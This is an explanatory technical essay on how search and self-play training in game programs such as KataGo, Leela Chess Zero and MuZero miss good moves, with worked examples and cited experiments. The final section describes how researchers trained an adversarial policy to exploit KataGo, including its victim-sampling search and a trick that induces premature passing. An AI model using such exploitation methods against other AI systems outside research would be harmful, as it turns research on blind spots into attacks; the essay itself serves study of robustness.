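Problem C.11, in its modified form, has 29 separate fights and four winning moves: G13, L4, P9 and Q17. KataGo gave these moves priors close to those of the losing moves it considered. It slightly favored the losing moves at first, but at about 1,600 visits P9's value rose sharply and KataGo began to choose it. With more search, P9's value fell and KataGo switched to C5, which loses.

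At every search budget, KataGo gave high winning chances to C.11's losing moves as well as its winning ones. P9's brief lead therefore doesn't show that the shorter search evaluated the position better. To tell the winning moves from the losing ones, the search would have had to follow dozens of moves across many fights that the players can take in almost any order, and get nearly all of them right.

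### Chess endings, where the search can reach the truth

The evidence from chess is more favourable. For positions with up to seven pieces, programmers have worked backwards from every checkmate and stored the correct results in tablebases. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used these to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, on all non-trivial positions with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

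In endings with king and queen against king and rook, the strong network made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.6 million positions without search, and 46 with a search of 400 visits per move. When each side had a king and a pawn, 400 visits reduced the mistakes from 20,884 to 423 in 4.7 million positions. In three-piece endings, the search removed every mistake. Haque and colleagues broke the mistakes down by difficulty for the queen-against-rook ending, and those that remained after search all came in positions where checkmate was many moves away.

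In some positions, the prior and the evaluation rank moves differently. In one, the queen move Qg1 wins and Qa1 only draws. The policy network gave Qa1 a slightly higher prior, 0.107 against 0.097 for Qg1. But the value network scored the position after Qg1 at 0.35 and the one after Qa1 at 0.01, so the search switched to the winning move after only a few visits.

In another position, the king move Kd3 wins and Kc3 draws, but the policy and value networks both favoured Kc3. Kc3 had a prior of 0.32 and a value of 0.91, compared with 0.28 and 0.85 for Kd3. The search put most of its visits into Kc3 and chose Kd3 only after about 12,000 visits. In a different position, the policy network alone would have played the winning pawn move d4, but the search at first chose a king move that draws. The value of d4 jumped at about 2,200 visits, when the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and the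 program played d4 from 2,700 visits onwards.

Haque and colleagues conclude that search corrects the policy where the value network is accurate, and that a small search can make play worse where it is not. A deeper search eventually corrected the errors in the chess endings they analysed, but it did not do so for KataGo in C.3. This may be because the games differ in how soon the search reaches a clear result. A chess ending becomes simpler as pieces leave the board, so the search soon reaches checkmates or positions that the network evaluates accurately. In the Go problems, a half-point difference may become visible only after dozens of moves.

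### When the program also has to predict what happens next

MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the rules. Given an internal description of the current situation and an action, the model predicts the next description and any reward. These predictions may not match what the action would really lead to, so the search can choose a sensible line, evaluate its final situation accurately, and still be wrong because those actions would not have led there.

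In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured these errors in three tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and bouncing a ball to knock out bricks (the Atari game Breakout). They trained 20 or 30 copies of MuZero on each task, then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the game gave.

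When the program behaved as usual, its predictions were very accurate over short sequences of actions and less accurate over longer ones. He et al. then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in each of the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the program was to choose them. In all three games, the prediction error was larger for less likely sequences.

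The model learns from games that the program played, in which it mostly chose actions that its policy and search already favoured. Training corrects the model's errors on the sequences in those games. For a sequence that the program almost never tries, the model gets little or no correction and extrapolates from more familiar cases. The search makes the problem worse because it looks for the highest score, so among many poorly predicted sequences it tends to pick one that the model overrates.

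To see how far the model could improve on the policy, He and colleagues replaced the value network's leaf evaluations with random playouts inside the model. In Breakout, this search improved with more simulations but never beat the policy network playing without search. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, it overtook the policy, but by much less than the same search did using the real game.

The Breakout result concerns the model alone. The complete MuZero program, with its value network, scored substantially higher than its policy alone in all three games. He and colleagues also cite Hamrick and colleagues, who found that planning with a fully trained MuZero added little to the policy in most tasks, even with large budgets. That may partly be because the policy was already close to optimal.

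He and colleagues also tested whether a model can accurately evaluate a better policy than the one it learned from. They used models from early in training to evaluate the same program's later, better behaviour. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, so a deeper search with the early model would have been unlikely to find the improved behaviour.

Removing the policy's influence can make such a search worse. When He et al. gave every action the same prior, the search could still find good actions using the real game, but with the learned model it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole, they confirmed that the policy's prior kept the search on action sequences that the model predicted more accurately. MuZero's prior therefore limits the search but also protects it from some of the model's errors. Giving unlikely actions more visits, an obvious remedy for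 a prior that neglects good moves, would send the search to where the model's predictions are least accurate.

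## How training on its own searches preserves a blind spot

During training, the network learns to copy the visit shares of its own earlier searches. This usually improves the network. But if a search gives a good move too few visits, the network learns an even lower prior for that move, and the next search starts from that prior.

### The loop through visit counts

When a move has a low prior, the search visits it rarely, so it gets a low training target. Training on that target lowers the move's prior further.

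Suppose a position has two moves, A and B. A gives a winning chance of 0.50, and the value network scores it correctly. B is better, but only because of a follow-up that the search finds on its 20th visit to B. Until then every visit to B scores 0.40, and afterwards every visit scores 0.80. The policy network starts with priors of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Each search makes 100 visits using KataGo's selection rule, and training then sets each move's prior to exactly its share of those visits.

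| Round | Prior of B | Visits to B out of 100 | Budget that would reach the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 17 | about 120 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 9 | about 290 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 4 | about 770 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2 | about 3,000 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0 | about 10,000 |

In round 1, the search would find the follow-up with three more visits. By round 5, finding it takes about 10,000 visits. The 100-visit search doesn't try B at all, so B's next training target is zero.

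B's prior falls because B looks worse than A. If the two moves looked equally good, the visits would roughly follow the priors, and training would leave them largely unchanged. The formula for visit shares given earlier implies that one round multiplies B's odds against A by (α − q(A))/(α − q(B)). This factor is below 1 whenever A has the higher average, and in round 1 it is about 0.48. If B looked only one percentage point worse, the factor would be about 0.91, and B's odds would still fall tenfold in about 25 rounds. The same arithmetic improves a network by raising the priors of moves that look better, and it does harm only when the search's averages are wrong.

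Real training is less extreme than this example because the network changes a little at a time and its priors never reach exactly zero. KataGo also replaces a quarter of each root prior with random noise during training, so neglected moves get some extra visits. These help only if enough of them fall within a single search, because B needs 20 visits in one tree. One visit in each of 20 separate searches would never reach the follow-up. Wu also removes a move from KataGo's training target if a correction for forced exploration leaves it with a single visit.

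Training a policy on its own searches is most dangerous early on. The developer of the Go program p3achygo, p3achyjr, points out that the policy can settle on one of two nearly equal moves before the value network has learned to tell them apart.

### When a search makes the policy worse

The move a search recommends should be worth at least as much, on average, as a move sampled from the policy. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows how a small search can fail this test. In its example, three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from these priors finds the good one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.2. A search with two visits tries only the first two moves, and whichever it recommends scores 0.

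The training target is then 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network learns to avoid the third move, which is the only good one. AlphaZero's selection rule produces these same two visits. With a larger budget, its fourth visit would go to the third move and reveal that move's value.

The number of visits therefore matters a lot. Danihelka and colleagues trained MuZero to play Go on a 9-by-9 board, where a player has at most 82 moves to choose from, using between 2 and 200 visits per move. With 16 or fewer, it failed to learn. Every program was tested with 800 visits per move, so a search at least 50 times longer than in training did not make up for the poor network. A modified program that uses Gumbel sampling to choose root moves at random learned even with 2 visits. On the full-size board, with 400 visits per move, ordinary MuZero played very well.

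Searches with such budgets omit fewer moves. KataGo's full training searches grew to 1,000 visits, but by the estimate given earlier, a search of that size still omits root moves with priors below about 0.1% unless noise raises those priors.

Training on visit counts can also reinforce bad moves. Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues demonstrated this in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (2019) with a task called Tightrope, a chain of 11 states with 100 actions in each. Some actions lead to the next state and the others end the attempt. If 95 of the 100 actions end the attempt, a search that tries ten different actions at random has a 58% chance of trying only those. The ten actions still receive all the visits, so training on visit counts makes the program more likely to try them again.

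A program trained on visit counts, as AlphaZero is, often failed at the Tightrope task when its search budget was small and most actions were fatal. It still failed when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the networks with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for each state, so inaccurate networks cannot be the cause. Training on the values found by the search worked much better. A fatal action's low value steers the next search away from it, whereas its visit count records only that the search tried it. With large budgets, both methods solved the task reliably.

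### The loop through positions

A network can also stay wrong about a position because self-play never reaches it. Suppose the value network scores a position as bad for White when it is actually good. White's search rejects the move that leads there, so no game result contradicts the score. If the network had instead scored a bad position as good, White would have entered it and lost, and training on those losses would have lowered the score.

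Even when the position arises, self-play may confirm the error. Both players use the same network, so if White has a winning move to which the policy gives a low probability, White probably misses it and loses. The value network then learns to predict a loss for White, which is accurate for the program's own games but wrong under best play.

Hamrick and colleagues saw the effects of such missing experience in tasks where a program stacks blocks. One version of the program trained its network only on the results of actions selected by a search with ten simulations. Because the search filtered out most of the bad actions, the network seldom learned how bad they were. The program's performance dropped sharply when it acted without search. In two of the three tasks, searching much longer than in training could also hurt performance, since the search relied on the network's poor estimates. Also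 training the network on the values the search had computed, including those for actions it rejected, improved performance in all three tasks.

Another reason AlphaZero's training games cover a limited range of positions is that they all begin from the standard starting position, and the program picks moves partly at random only during the first few turns. Trudeau (2023) argues in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that this leaves positions deeper in the game poorly explored. Trudeau's alternative starts many games from positions saved from earlier play. With this change, the program needed fewer training examples to reach a given strength in Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go.

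A network can also lose knowledge that it no longer uses. According to the release notes for KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, after months of training on the small board, the network had apparently forgotten some important 19x19 opening sequences, and its evaluations on that board had become worse. The change is less drastic in ordinary training, but a Go player called sunshower reported a ladder that an earlier KataGo network played correctly and a later one misplayed after more than 500,000 visits.

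### The flying dagger

The best-documented example of missing positions in Go is Mi Yuting's flying dagger, an opening sequence named after a professional player. It begins when one player invades a corner and branches into many lines in which one inexact move can badly damage a player's position. In the forum post *Flying dagger tesujis*, Wu (writing as lightvector, 2021) described some of these lines as very difficult for programs trained without aid, or even as outright blind spots.

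To correct this, Wu added the missing positions to KataGo's training. For KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, between 5% and 10% of the training data involved positions from human games and other outside sources. Some were starting points for self-play, and others were "hint" positions, each paired with an unexpected move that might be good, which the program had to search more deeply. The outside sources supplied positions and moves to explore, but KataGo still played out the games itself and learned from its own results.

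The release notes say that the new networks should play the flying dagger much better, though perhaps not perfectly. The new networks might also be slightly weaker against earlier KataGo networks, possibly because they had to learn shapes that rarely occur in self-play. Fixing a blind spot can therefore look like a loss of strength if networks are tested only through self-play.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues later trained a Go program without these positions. It used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. They estimate that it played about as well as the strongest human professionals when it used 32,768 search visits per move (*Vision transformer*, 2024).

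They then commissioned games against Ryan Li, a professional player, in which the program used 65,536 search visits per move. Li began the first game with the flying dagger. The program made several small errors, then larger ones at moves 34, 36 and 38, and never recovered. In a rematch Li agreed to avoid the sequence, and the program won.

One game is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the earlier experience with KataGo. Two different kinds of network had trouble with the same opening when their training lacked these positions, so the type of network is unlikely to be the cause.

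Supplying positions works only if someone knows which ones to supply. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (lightvector, 2021), Wu asked forum users to send in opening sequences that KataGo misjudged, so that KataGo could play them out in training. Wu added that KataGo sometimes misses a move because it has overlooked another move deeper in the line, and that the deeper move is then the real blind spot. According to *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo also began training in December 2022 on hand-written positions with cyclic groups, in which connected stones form a closed loop around other stones.

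The supplied positions may have to make up a large part of the training. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes teaching KataGo a single famous problem, Igo Hatsuyoron 120, by starting about 70% of self-play games from positions in it. The other 30% were ordinary games, partly to keep KataGo good at normal play.

### Nim and a rule that networks learn poorly

More positions do not help much if the network cannot learn the pattern in them. The game of Nim shows this problem. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

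Writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the ones in each column shows who is winning. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player wins by making every column even. For example, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0101 and 1001, so the counts are one, two, one and five. Taking 7 counters from the heap of 9 wins, because it leaves 2 (0010) and changes the counts to zero, two, two and four.

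In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven heaps. With five heaps, its value network identified the winner in about 90% of positions. With six it was right a little over 60% of the time, and with seven about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The policy network was also close to random with seven heaps.

In the five-heap position above, the policy network gave a prior of 97.4% to a losing move, taking 8 counters from the heap of 9. The value network correctly scored that move as almost certain to lose, but the search still did not find the winning move. Judging by the published percentages, the search visited the winning move once in each run of up to 65,536 visits, and about nine times in a run of 4.2 million. Presumably, the value network misjudged the resulting position on the first visit, and the winning move's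 tiny prior then kept the search from returning to it.

Search did correct the policy in a six-heap position where the policy's favourite move had a prior of 47.4%. The only winning move received three of the first 1,024 visits, but its share rose to 54% after 65,536 visits and 99% after 4.2 million.

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find out whether the program lacked data or failed to learn from it. The five-heap board has only 3,840 positions, so they replaced the networks with lookup tables and kept the rest of the training the same. The policy table reached an accuracy of about 80%, roughly twice that of the policy network. Its accuracy rose as the games reached more positions, so lack of data was part of the problem, but the network also learned less from the same kind of training. The tables made little difference to the accuracy of the value estimates on this board.

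The second experiment changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy in this game is to take one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds of training. This shows that the training code and the description of the board worked. The result is weaker evidence about parity (whether a count is odd or even), because the new game is also much easier in other ways.

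Parity is difficult for a network to learn because a partly correct rule is almost useless. In Nim, if one heap is hidden, the others may give no indication of who is winning. In Go, seeing most of the board usually gives a good idea of the result. A Go network that has learned only a few rough patterns plays better than a random one, so its games become better training data. A Nim network's early games contain many mistakes, so their results often label winning positions as lost. Zhou and Riis report from earlier work that even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network no better than guessing at parity.

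Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proves that a restricted class of shallow, low-precision networks cannot compute parity on boards of every size. Ordinary networks fall outside this class, so the theorem does not rule out learning Nim. Riis also trained ordinary networks on 20-heap positions. In each example, the opponent had just moved from a losing position by changing one heap, and the network had to find the winning reply. With a million examples each, a network that saw only the current board did badly, but one that also saw the previous board learned the task. The extra input let it compare the two boards to find what had changed, without working out the parity of every column from scratch. Riis does not claim that self-play would discover such a solution.

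### Why self-play corrects most early errors

KataGo's training began with random play, so at first nearly all of its network's predictions about Go were wrong. After 19 days it had surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, using about a fiftieth of the computation. Self-play must therefore correct the great majority of errors.

One reason is that the rules, not the network, decide the result of every game, so the network can first learn to judge positions close to the end. Searches from slightly earlier positions then reach evaluations that are mostly right, and the improvement can spread backwards through the game. An untrained policy also gives no move a much higher probability than the others, so the search tries many moves before training entrenches any of them.

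Common errors are the easiest to correct. If a network misjudges a shape that appears in thousands of games, one side eventually plays the refutation and wins, and what the network learns carries over to similar positions. Wu speeds this up by also training KataGo to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. A network that misjudged one corner then gets a correction for that corner, whereas a win or loss alone doesn't show where the mistake was.

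The flying dagger offers fewer such opportunities, because the refutation may require several unlikely moves in a sequence that self-play seldom enters. Wu's method of supplying positions starts the game after some of those moves. Wu writes that it works when KataGo does not find a move beforehand but "agrees" that it is good after playing the position out. In Nim with seven heaps, the network could not make that judgment even for ordinary positions. After 4.2 million visits on the opening board, two of the winning moves had received only 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, while an even split among the 49 legal moves would have given each about 2%.

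## Ways to make the search look wider

In training, a good move with a tiny prior goes unnoticed unless some search visits it often enough to reveal its value. Programmers can use several methods to give extra visits to moves with low priors. Most of these methods operate only during training, where a wasted search does little harm and the network can learn from any good move the search finds.

### Noise at the root

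AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root of each search in self-play. KataGo does the same in its longer training searches, using the formula that Wu gives:

P = 0.75 · P(raw) + 0.25 · η

P(raw) is the policy network's output, and η is a set of random shares, one for each legal move, that add up to 1. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution and are more even when its parameter α is higher. AlphaZero uses a very low α for Go, 0.03, so a few moves get nearly everything.

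On an empty board, this setting gives about seven of the 362 possible moves a share of the noise above 0.04, enough to raise each one's prior to at least 1%. Most of the others get almost nothing. Any one neglected move therefore has about a 2% chance of a substantial boost in a given search. If the noise were spread evenly, it would raise every prior by only 0.0007, usually too little for a neglected move to get a first visit within AlphaZero's 800 simulations.

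KataGo sets α to 0.03 · 361 divided by the number of legal moves, so about seven moves get a large share of the noise on small or crowded boards too. Later versions also shape the noise, so that half of it still treats all legal moves alike and the other half favours moves whose priors are well above those of most other moves, even if those priors are tiny. An overlooked good move is more likely to be in that group than among moves that make no sense.

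Only a quarter of KataGo's self-play moves come from these longer searches. The rest come from quick searches of 100 to 200 visits, which do not train the policy and use no noise, so noise does less harm to the quality of the games. As Trudeau and Bowling note, noise makes AlphaZero play worse, and the value network then learns from the results of weaker play.

### Flattening the prior

KataGo also raises each root prior to the power 1/T, where the temperature T is 1.03, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Any temperature above 1 makes small priors larger and large ones smaller. At 1.03, a prior of 0.0001 becomes about 0.00013, which makes little difference to a single search. Wu took the idea from another Go program, SAI, to make the policy converge more stably over many rounds of training.

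In the two-move example from the previous section, B's prior drifted towards zero even if B looked only one percentage point worse than A. With a root temperature of 1.03, the prior would stop falling at about 4%, where the flattening restores as much as training takes away. If B looked ten points worse, its prior would fall below one in a billion before the two effects balanced. Root temperature therefore preserves moves that look nearly as good as the favourite, but does little for a move that the search badly misjudges.

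### Forced playouts

Noise may bring a good move its first visit and still fail to reveal it, because a poor first evaluation can stop the search from returning. KataGo therefore sets a minimum number of visits for some root moves:

minimum = √(2 · P · N)

P is the prior after noise, and N is the number of visits the search has made so far. Until a move reaches its minimum, the search chooses it ahead of all others.

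The rule applies only to root moves that already have at least one visit. In a search of 600 visits, a move with a prior of 0.0001 has a minimum of √0.12, or about 0.35, which would force a first visit if the rule covered untried moves. Because the ordinary selection rule would take about 10,000 visits to reach this move, it gets no visits unless noise raises its prior. If noise raises the prior to 0.05, the search tries the move after about 20 visits, and the minimum by the end is 7.7, which means eight visits.

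Eight visits protect a move from one unlucky evaluation, but they are too few for a move like B, whose strength appeared only on its 20th visit. Forcing a 20th visit in a 600-visit search requires a prior above 0.30, and noise can add at most 0.25 to the prior.

The network learns from visit shares, so forced visits to bad moves would teach it to play them. Wu prevents this with target pruning. After the search, KataGo removes forced visits from every move except the most-visited one, stopping before a move's PUCT score would reach that of the most-visited move. Suppose the most-visited move has a prior of 0.8, a value of 0.10 (on KataGo's scale from −1 to 1) and 560 of 600 visits. Another move has a prior of 0.05, a value of −0.30 and eight visits. Pruning removes five of the eight and leaves the three that PUCT would have made anyway. If the second move's value were 0.20, it would keep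 all eight.

Pruning lets the search explore more widely without training the policy to do the same. Wu reports from informal tests that other selection formulas can improve KataGo's match play but disrupt its training, unless something like pruning separates the search's exploration from what the policy learns.

### Gumbel sampling

Danihelka and colleagues replaced the noise and PUCT at the root with another procedure. PUCT comes from the slot-machine problem, in which every coin spent on a bad machine is a loss. At the root of a search, visiting a bad move takes only time and only the final choice matters, so the search can divide its visits more evenly among the candidates.

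The procedure begins by drawing a random number g(a) for each legal move from a standard Gumbel distribution and adding it to the logarithm of the move's prior. The move with the highest total is a random sample from the prior. The m moves with the highest totals are m samples without replacement, so no move appears twice. In Go, m is 16 or the number of visits, whichever is smaller.

Sampling without replacement makes neglected moves much more likely to be drawn. Suppose ten moves share 99% of the prior equally, and the other 352 share the remaining 1%. With replacement, 16 draws would mostly repeat the ten favourites, and each neglected move would have about a 0.05% chance of being drawn. Without replacement, the favourites run out and the other six draws go to neglected moves, which raises each one's chance to about 1.7%.

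The search then narrows the candidates by sequential halving. It divides its visits equally among several phases. In each phase, it visits every remaining candidate equally often, then drops the worse half. With 200 visits and 16 candidates, the schedule is roughly as follows:

| Phase | Candidates | New visits for each | Total visits for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
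| 3 | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| 4 | 2 | 25 | 46 |

The search ranks the candidates by

g(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a)), with σ(q) = (50 + n) · q

where q(a) is the move's average value between 0 and 1, and n is the visit count of the most-visited move. After phase 1, a lead of ten percentage points adds 5.3 to a move's total, enough to outweigh a prior 200 times smaller. Move B would reach its 20th visit in phase 3, provided it survived two cuts while it still looked worse than it was.

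The training target changes as well. Visit counts give an unvisited move a target of zero. Danihelka and colleagues instead complete the list of values by giving each unvisited move an estimate of the prior's average value, Σ P(a) · q(a). They then train the policy towards

target(a) ∝ P(a) · exp(σ(q(a)))

In the three-move example from the previous section, a search with two visits missed the only good move, the third, so training on the visit counts led the network never to play it. The prior's average value in this example is 0.2. If the program uses the correct average, it assigns 0.2 to the third move and 0 to the others, and the target gives the third move nearly all the probability. If it wrongly estimates the average as 0, the target equals the old prior and does no harm.

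### What the guarantee promises

Danihelka and colleagues prove that the move this search chooses satisfies

E[q(chosen move)] ≥ Σ P(a) · q(a)

The left side is the chosen move's value, averaged over the random draws. The right side is the average value of a move sampled from the prior. The proof assumes that the search visits every move it draws and learns each move's correct value.

Whatever the random numbers are, the move with the highest g(a) + log P(a) is a sample from the prior, and it is always among the candidates. The search chooses another candidate only if σ(q) makes up for that candidate's lower total. Since σ increases with q, the other candidate must have a higher value. The chosen move is therefore never worse than the sampled one, either in a single draw or on average. Dirichlet noise does not guarantee this, because adding it to a perfect policy makes the policy worse.

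The guarantee compares the search with the prior, not with the best move. If only one move wins and its prior is 0.0001, a search that finds it once in 10,000 tries satisfies the guarantee, because sampling from the prior does equally well. The method often does much better. In the three-move example with two visits, it draws the good move 49% of the time, compared with 20% for a single sample from the prior, but it still misses the move more than half the time.

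The assumption that the values are correct is a strong one. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a policy that is better according to the program's own estimates and one that is really better. A policy that is better by the estimates is also really better if the estimates are the true results of playing each move and then continuing with the current policy. Even then, the estimates can undervalue a move if the current policy would miss the right follow-up.

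Danihelka and colleagues set the random numbers to zero in Go matches, although leaving them in did not weaken play. Without them, the search considers only the moves with the highest priors. If it keeps 16 candidates, the move ranked 17th gets no visits however long the search runs, whereas PUCT would eventually try it. With the random numbers at zero, the proof shows only that the chosen move is at least as good as the move with the highest prior.

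### PUCT and Gumbel search at different budgets

Gumbel sampling helps most when the search has few visits, as in Danihelka and colleagues' 9-by-9 Go experiments described earlier. With 400 visits on the full-size board, Gumbel MuZero only matched or slightly exceeded ordinary MuZero.

*MiniZero* (Ti-Rong Wu et al., 2023) compared AlphaZero and MuZero with their Gumbel versions in 9-by-9 Go and Othello. It trained AlphaZero and MuZero with 200 visits per move, and each Gumbel version once with 2 visits and once with 16. Each program trained on 600,000 games and used 400 visits per move in testing. In Go, both 200-visit programs beat all four Gumbel programs. Gumbel AlphaZero learned slowly with 2 visits but ended up about as strong as with 16. In Othello, AlphaZero with 200 visits was again the strongest, and the Gumbel programs did as well with 2 visits as with 16.

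The budgets differ, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the selection rule. Wu and Guei's team also trained three Othello programs for equal time. A round of training took about 379 seconds for AlphaZero and 23 for Gumbel AlphaZero with 2 visits. The Gumbel program therefore completed 4,860 rounds to AlphaZero's 300, but the two were about equally strong after training. Gumbel AlphaZero with 16 visits was slightly weaker than both.

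The same experiments suggest that a wide search is more useful once the evaluation is good. One version of the Gumbel programs started with 2 visits per move and increased to 200, with the same total budget as a constant 16 visits. It was weaker than the constant version for most of training but stronger at the end in both games. In Othello, the AlphaZero version gained 276 Elo points over the last sixth of training, as its searches grew longer.

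To isolate the effect of the selection rule, Oren and colleagues gave several search methods the same network and had them play each other at chess and 9-by-9 Go, with budgets of 8, 24, 64, 128 and 256 visits. PUCT was the weakest method in nearly every setting. However, the network was trained with Gumbel search, which may have favoured the Gumbel methods, and the largest budget was far below what KataGo uses in serious play.

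The strongest method at every budget was a new form of Gumbel search. It weights each move's value by that move's own visit count, whereas the standard form uses the most-visited move's count for every move. It also adds a network output that estimates a separate value for each move, so untried moves no longer all get the same assumed value. This output also helped PUCT considerably. But when Oren and colleagues compared the output's estimates with evaluations one move later, the errors varied most for the moves that had received the least search, which a wider search needs to evaluate.

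### Starting games from saved positions

A program can also explore more widely by changing where its training games begin. Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit, mentioned in the previous section, draws some starting positions at random from an archive and then varies the first few moves as usual.

Two kinds of archive have been tried as sources of starting positions for new games. One contains positions from earlier games, and the other also includes positions that a search examined but the game never reached. The second kind can stop a program from repeatedly avoiding a position that its value network wrongly scores as bad. If any search has entered that position, a later game may start there and produce a result that contradicts the score. However, the program draws evenly from the archive, so it rarely chooses a position that its searches rarely reach.

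In 9-by-9 Go, the versions of Go-Exploit won 75% to 80% of their games against AlphaZero after 300 rounds of training, and 64% to 67% after 900 rounds. Against a fixed opponent, the programs eventually reached similar win rates, so the main benefit was faster learning. Some of that benefit may have come from shorter games. Games that start midway end sooner, and Go-Exploit completed about twice as many per round, which gave the value network more results to learn from.

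Go-Exploit's value network also predicted results more accurately. Its average squared error on positions from inside the search was 0.165 to 0.179, compared with 0.244 for AlphaZero. But these were results of each program's own games, and if both sides miss the same winning move, a network can predict the result correctly and still misjudge the position.

KataGo also varies its starting positions. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), it either plays several random moves chosen by the policy network or slightly changes a position from an earlier game. In Connect Four, Trudeau and Bowling found that KataGo's approach was a small improvement on AlphaZero and Go-Exploit was a larger one. Adding forced playouts and target pruning to Go-Exploit made it learn faster still. The methods seem to complement each other, since Go-Exploit changes which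 positions come up, while forced playouts and target pruning change which moves get visits there.

### Errors that a wider search leaves in place

| Method | Where it acts | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet noise | Root | Training |
| Root temperature | Root | Training |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | Root moves with at least one visit | Training |
| Gumbel sampling | Root | Training, and matches without the random numbers |
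| Go-Exploit | First position of a game | Training |

Programs add randomness only at the root because the search averages everything below it. Danihelka and colleagues advise against random choices deeper in the tree because they would make the values less reliable. A plan that needs two unlikely moves therefore gets help with only the first. The second may get its own noise if the game reaches that position, but the program first has to play a move that looks bad. Suppose noise lifts each move in one search out of 50, and the program plays the first move in one of every 200 games in which noise has lifted it. The program would then play the first move and have noise lift the second about once in every 500,000 times the starting position arises. KataGo's main training run had 4.2 million games, which may be enough for a position that arises constantly, but not for a rare one.

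The value a program assumes for untried moves affects every position in the tree. Wu and colleagues set it to the sum of the tried moves' values divided by one more than the number of tried moves, as if the search had also tried one losing move. Compared with assuming zero, this made AlphaZero stronger in 9-by-9 Go but not in Othello.

None of these changes to the search corrects the value network. If the network misjudges the positions after a move, extra visits to that move mostly return more wrong scores. In endgame problem C.3, for example, KataGo searched the winning move early and still rejected it, so adding noise would have made little difference. Go-Exploit can supply new game results to learn from, but they help only if the program plays well enough from the games' starting positions to show who should win.

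Training on completed values can entrench this kind of error faster than training on visit counts. Suppose a Gumbel search of 200 visits wrongly values a move ten percentage points below the favourite. By the end of the search, σ multiplies values by about 96, so the training target divides the move's odds relative to the favourite by about 15,000. In the two-move example, one round of training on visit counts roughly halved those odds. The network moves only part of the way towards any one target, but the Gumbel target lowers an undervalued move's odds much more.

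Oren and colleagues' version changes the policy less when a move's value comes from only a few visits. Its derivation assumes errors are random and average out to zero. In small maze problems where the errors also had a consistent bias, the method still did better than the alternatives, though by less. A blind spot in Go is an extreme case of this bias. Each additional visit makes the method treat the move's value as more reliable, even if all the visits repeat the same mistake.

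## The cyclic attack on KataGo

Ordinary opponents seldom lead a Go program into positions it misjudges. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to do this. It found two weaknesses in KataGo that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited before. One attack tricks KataGo into passing too early, but KataGo can stop it with a short search. The other, an attack on cyclic groups, still won most games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

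### Training an adversary against a frozen victim

The adversary could only place stones or pass. The victim was a frozen copy of KataGo that did not train on the games it lost, and it used the strongest network that had a reliable rating at the time. The adversary could run this network on any position and read the outputs, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but it could not see the network's parameters.

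Wang and colleagues trained the adversary much as Wu had trained KataGo, except that the adversary played against the victim instead of itself and learned only from positions where it was to move. Its network started with random weights, was much smaller than KataGo's, and needed about a fiftieth of the computation per position.

The search also had to change, because an ordinary search assumes that the opponent will choose the replies that look best to the searching program. It therefore gives no value to a trap that has a good answer, even if the actual opponent would miss that answer. Whenever a line reached the victim's turn, the adversary's search instead sampled a reply from KataGo's policy network. If the network gave a blunder a 90% chance, about nine in ten visits followed the blunder. On the adversary's own turns, the search used PUCT with the adversary's priors and values.

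This method treats KataGo as if it played without search, so it underestimates KataGo when it does search. Wang and colleagues also tried an exact version that runs KataGo's full search at each of the victim's turns. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, that version makes the adversary's search take about 4,096 times as much computation, so they trained the adversary with the simpler method and 600 visits per move.

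A randomly initialized network loses practically every game to full-strength KataGo, so it has almost no wins to learn from. The adversary therefore began against an early, weak KataGo network and moved on to a later one each time it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, Wang and colleagues raised KataGo's search budget in steps, roughly doubling it each time. In the longest training run, the budget rose from 2 visits to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

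### The passing trick

The first adversary trained only against KataGo playing without search. After training with about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest network. It secures one corner, scatters a few stones through KataGo's much larger territory, and gets KataGo to pass, then ends the game by passing too. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, an empty region that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player, so the scattered stones cancel most of KataGo's territory while the adversary's corner counts in full.

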